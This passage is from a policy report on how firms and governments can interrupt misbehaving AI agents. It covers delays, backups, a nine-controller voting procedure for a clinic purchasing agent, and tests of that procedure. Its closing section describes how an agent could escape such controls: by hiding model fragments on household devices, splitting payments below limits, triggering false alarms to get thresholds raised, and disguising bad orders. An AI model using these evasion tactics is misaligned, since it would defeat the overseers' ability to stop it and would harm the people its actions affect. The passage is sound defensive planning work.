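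A counter doesn't show why an agent is deleting records, though. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a paper on industrial safety, points out that people can recognise false alarms and prevent unnecessary shutdowns. A person can check the alarm before stopping anything if harm develops slowly, but if it develops quickly, the machine should act first and the person should check afterwards. ONR adds that operators should be able to start a safety system but not override it when it has acted correctly. Similarly, an AI system's duty officer could be allowed to extend an automatic pause but not to cancel it alone.

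### Manual controls, delays and offline records

When an agent controls physical equipment, Perez would require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password or technical knowledge. Someone who sees a kitchen fire could then stop the appliance without consulting anyone. The control works only for harm that people nearby can notice and interrupt.

The delay that Perez proposes before irreversible actions protects people only if it is longer than the time they take to respond. A group that improvises would need its bank to hold every payment for at least three and a half hours. The prepared group would need only half an hour, so preparation makes delays much less of a nuisance.

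Perez also recommends keeping offline copies of essential records and testing whether staff can restore them. These copies limit how much of the damage is permanent, but they have to go back far enough. If a faulty agent alters a few patient records every day and nobody notices for three weeks, a clinic that keeps each nightly copy for only a week will have no clean copy left. Keeping one copy from each of the last few months would solve this cheaply, although the clinic would still have to re-enter everything that changed since the clean copy was made. Perez would also give individuals the right to keep usable copies of their medical and financial records where no agent can reach them.

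### Planning before the emergency

Governments usually prepare for the emergencies they consider most likely, which can leave them unprepared for others. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. They suggest working through many different scenarios instead and asking what a government would have to be able to do in each. For example, a government could ask who would detect a model that escaped to rented cloud servers today, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need.

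The team tried this on 13 of the 65 government capabilities it had listed. Most would not be ready in time without advance preparation. Mobilising institutions was useful in more scenarios than almost anything else, but it was decisive in only 4 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed AI systems. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI system, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. If each of those 12 independently worked 95 percent of the time, all 12 would work together only 54 percent of the time. These results are tentative because the team did the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice.

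Companies may not be much better prepared. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent said their organisations had no tested way to stop an active AI agent in real time.

Perez wants every firm involved to accept an interruption plan before a system goes into use, which would mainly save time on convening and execution. EU law already requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, but that agreement covers the help the provider needs to comply with the law and need not cover stopping the system. Perez also wants emergency orders from governments to state their reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials show they are still necessary. Expiry protects firms from forgotten orders,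 but it requires officials to renew every order that is still needed.

The last preparation is a minimum service that works without the agent. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or supply water during an AI shutdown. He notes that American continuity rules for these sectors require recovery plans, but not the ability to provide the service without AI. The regulator would also need a plan for doing its own work without the system it is trying to stop.

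A minimum service can take far fewer people than a full replacement. If an agent places 60 orders a day for a chain of clinics and one person can place 15, replacing the agent completely would take four people. If only a quarter of the orders are urgent, one person can handle those for a few days.

A minimum service also makes it easier to decide to stop. In an earlier example, if nobody could take over the system's work, controllers could reasonably wait until the probability of danger passed 9 percent. If a minimum service removed four fifths of the harm from a false stop, that threshold would fall to 2 percent. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about national infrastructure, arguing that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know society can cope with it.

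### A procedure for nine controllers

Suppose the clinics' purchasing agent uses a developer's model and runs on a cloud company's servers. The clinics, the developer and the cloud company each appoint three controllers and keep one on duty at all times. Before the clinics start using the agent, all nine controllers meet to exchange keys and telephone numbers, and the three organisations sign a plan.

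1. If the agent places more than 20 orders in an hour, software on a separate machine immediately blocks new orders and payments. It pages the three duty controllers over two networks.
2. The duty controllers have ten minutes to compare the orders with a log that the agent cannot alter. If the alarm is plainly false, any two of them can lift the block together.
3. Any one of them can pause the whole agent for an hour. If nobody responds within ten minutes, the software pauses it.
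4. During the pause, all nine controllers receive the same evidence over a separate channel, and vote before seeing one another's votes. Four signed votes make a stop order. With fewer than four, the agent resumes after the hour, with its limits halved for a day.
5. Each organisation carries out its part of the order in the sequence set out in the plan. The clinics ask the bank to hold payments and revoke the agent's keys, the cloud company saves the logs and shuts down the program, and the developer refuses requests from the clinics' account.
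6. The organisations check each other's work. The developer watches for new requests from the agent, the cloud company tests one of the revoked keys, and the clinics ask the bank and suppliers what they have received.
7. Clinic staff place urgent orders by telephone until the agent is running again.
8. Restarting takes six votes and a written explanation of the fault. For the first day the agent only drafts orders, and a person decides whether to send them.

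The block takes effect at once, so it can interrupt even a harm that lasts ten minutes, if that harm consists of orders or payments. Pausing the rest of the agent takes up to about 15 minutes. The full vote has no such deadline, because it decides only whether the agent stays off. Gruetzemacher recommends a "safe mode", similar to the supervised first day, in which people run diagnostics before they return a system to normal use.

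Since no organisation has more than three votes, every stop order needs support from at least two organisations. With the same voting probabilities as in the seven-controller example, the vote misses 0.3 percent of real dangers and approves a stop for 0.8 percent of false alarms.

### Three tests

**A false alarm.** The clinics begin a flu-vaccination campaign, and the agent places 30 genuine orders in an hour. The software blocks further orders. The clinics' duty controller knows about the campaign, the developer's duty controller finds nothing odd in the log, and they lift the block together after eight minutes. If this happened 50 times a year, the clinics would lose less than seven hours of ordering. They would lose 200 hours if the whole agent were halted for four hours each time.

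Blocking only a few risky actions for several minutes is the best answer to people who worry about frequent false stops. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that an AI kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if people used it too aggressively or without clear standards. That is a serious objection to halting a widely used model at every alarm, but a much weaker one to a short, limited block. However, if there are 50 harmless alarms a year, the controllers may get used to lifting the block without checking why it was triggered. They may also be tempted to raise the limit after each alarm, so the plan should let them change limits only at a scheduled review.

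Suppose the network between the alarm software and the controllers fails. The software normally sends each organisation an "all well" signal every minute, so after three missed signals the duty controllers know something is wrong. They call each other over the separate channel and pause the agent, because they can't see what it is doing. If the separate channel has failed too, then under the plan, each of them waits ten minutes and then stops whatever their own organisation controls. The agent would halt within about 18 minutes of the first failure, even though the controllers had been unable to speak to each other.

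An ordinary network fault would therefore stop the agent unnecessarily. The clinics can tolerate this if they keep a week's supply of medicine in stock. The same default would be reckless for more drastic measures. Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised, which makes sense for a single agent. But he also suggests that officials may need a protocol for shutting down critical infrastructure when they cannot reach the people in charge of it. If that protocol covered a national power grid, a communications failure could cause a catastrophic blackout.

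If none of the cloud company's controllers answers, the other six can still give a stop order, but they will miss 9.9 percent of real dangers instead of 0.3 percent. They can still carry out most of the order, because the clinics can revoke the keys and the developer can cut off the model. The agent's program may keep running after that, but it can do little. If the developer is absent instead, the clinics and the cloud company can stop the program.

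The clinics' absence would be worse, because the bank and the suppliers take instructions only from them. The plan should therefore authorise the bank in advance to hold payments when it receives an order signed by any four controllers. Restarting also becomes harder when an organisation is missing, since all six remaining controllers have to agree. Each organisation could name deputies from outside its own staff, such as its auditors, to vote in its place.

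An organisation may also refuse to take part. Perez quotes a member of the group that fought the Conficker worm, who recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit". A contract with penalties is stronger than a promise to cooperate, but it may not get anyone on the telephone within ten minutes. The safest arrangement is to divide the controls so that any two of the three organisations can contain the agent.

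### Where the procedure fails

The nine controllers can stop only machines that one of their organisations can reach. Gruetzemacher imagines a hostile system that splits its model into pieces and hides them on thousands of household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when it detects that people have relaxed their emergency measures. Nobody has observed anything this elaborate, but even one ordinary copy on an unknown server would survive the clinics' stop order. Limits at the receiving end would still offer some protection, because a bank that holds every large transfer for half an hour would also hold those sent by a surviving copy.

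Slow harm can stay below every limit. An agent that places 19 orders an hour never sets off the alarm, but it places 456 orders a day instead of the usual 60. A daily limit of 100 would catch that, but not an agent that buys slightly too much every week, or one that gradually takes over so much of the clinics' work that nobody remembers how to do it. Gruetzemacher calls the second problem "slow capture" when it happens across whole sectors over several years. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people could permanently lose control of their future in this way without any sudden disaster. A trigger based on unusual events doesn't work here, so the controllers need one based on the calendar. For example, they could count the stock by hand every three months and review which jobs staff can still do without the agent.

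An agent may also learn the triggers and work around them. It could split one large payment into many small ones, or find a harmful action that nobody thought to limit. It could also set off alarms with harmless actions until people raised the limits. Random checks are harder to avoid. If software that the agent cannot reach randomly picks one order in 20 for a person to check, an agent that places 60 bad orders has less than a 5 percent chance of escaping every check. But this works only if the person can recognise a bad order, and a capable agent might make its bad orders look exactly like good ones.

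Some services can't tolerate even a short halt. If an agent is balancing an electricity grid, pausing it for an hour could cause a blackout, and people would need time to understand the state of the grid before they could take over. A fallback has to take over immediately, such as conventional control software or an older, weaker AI model that engineers have already tested in the same job. The fallback has to be ready all the time, which is expensive, and it may do the job less well than the agent. It is easiest to insist on a fallback before the agent takes over the job, while the old equipment still works and the people who run it have not left.
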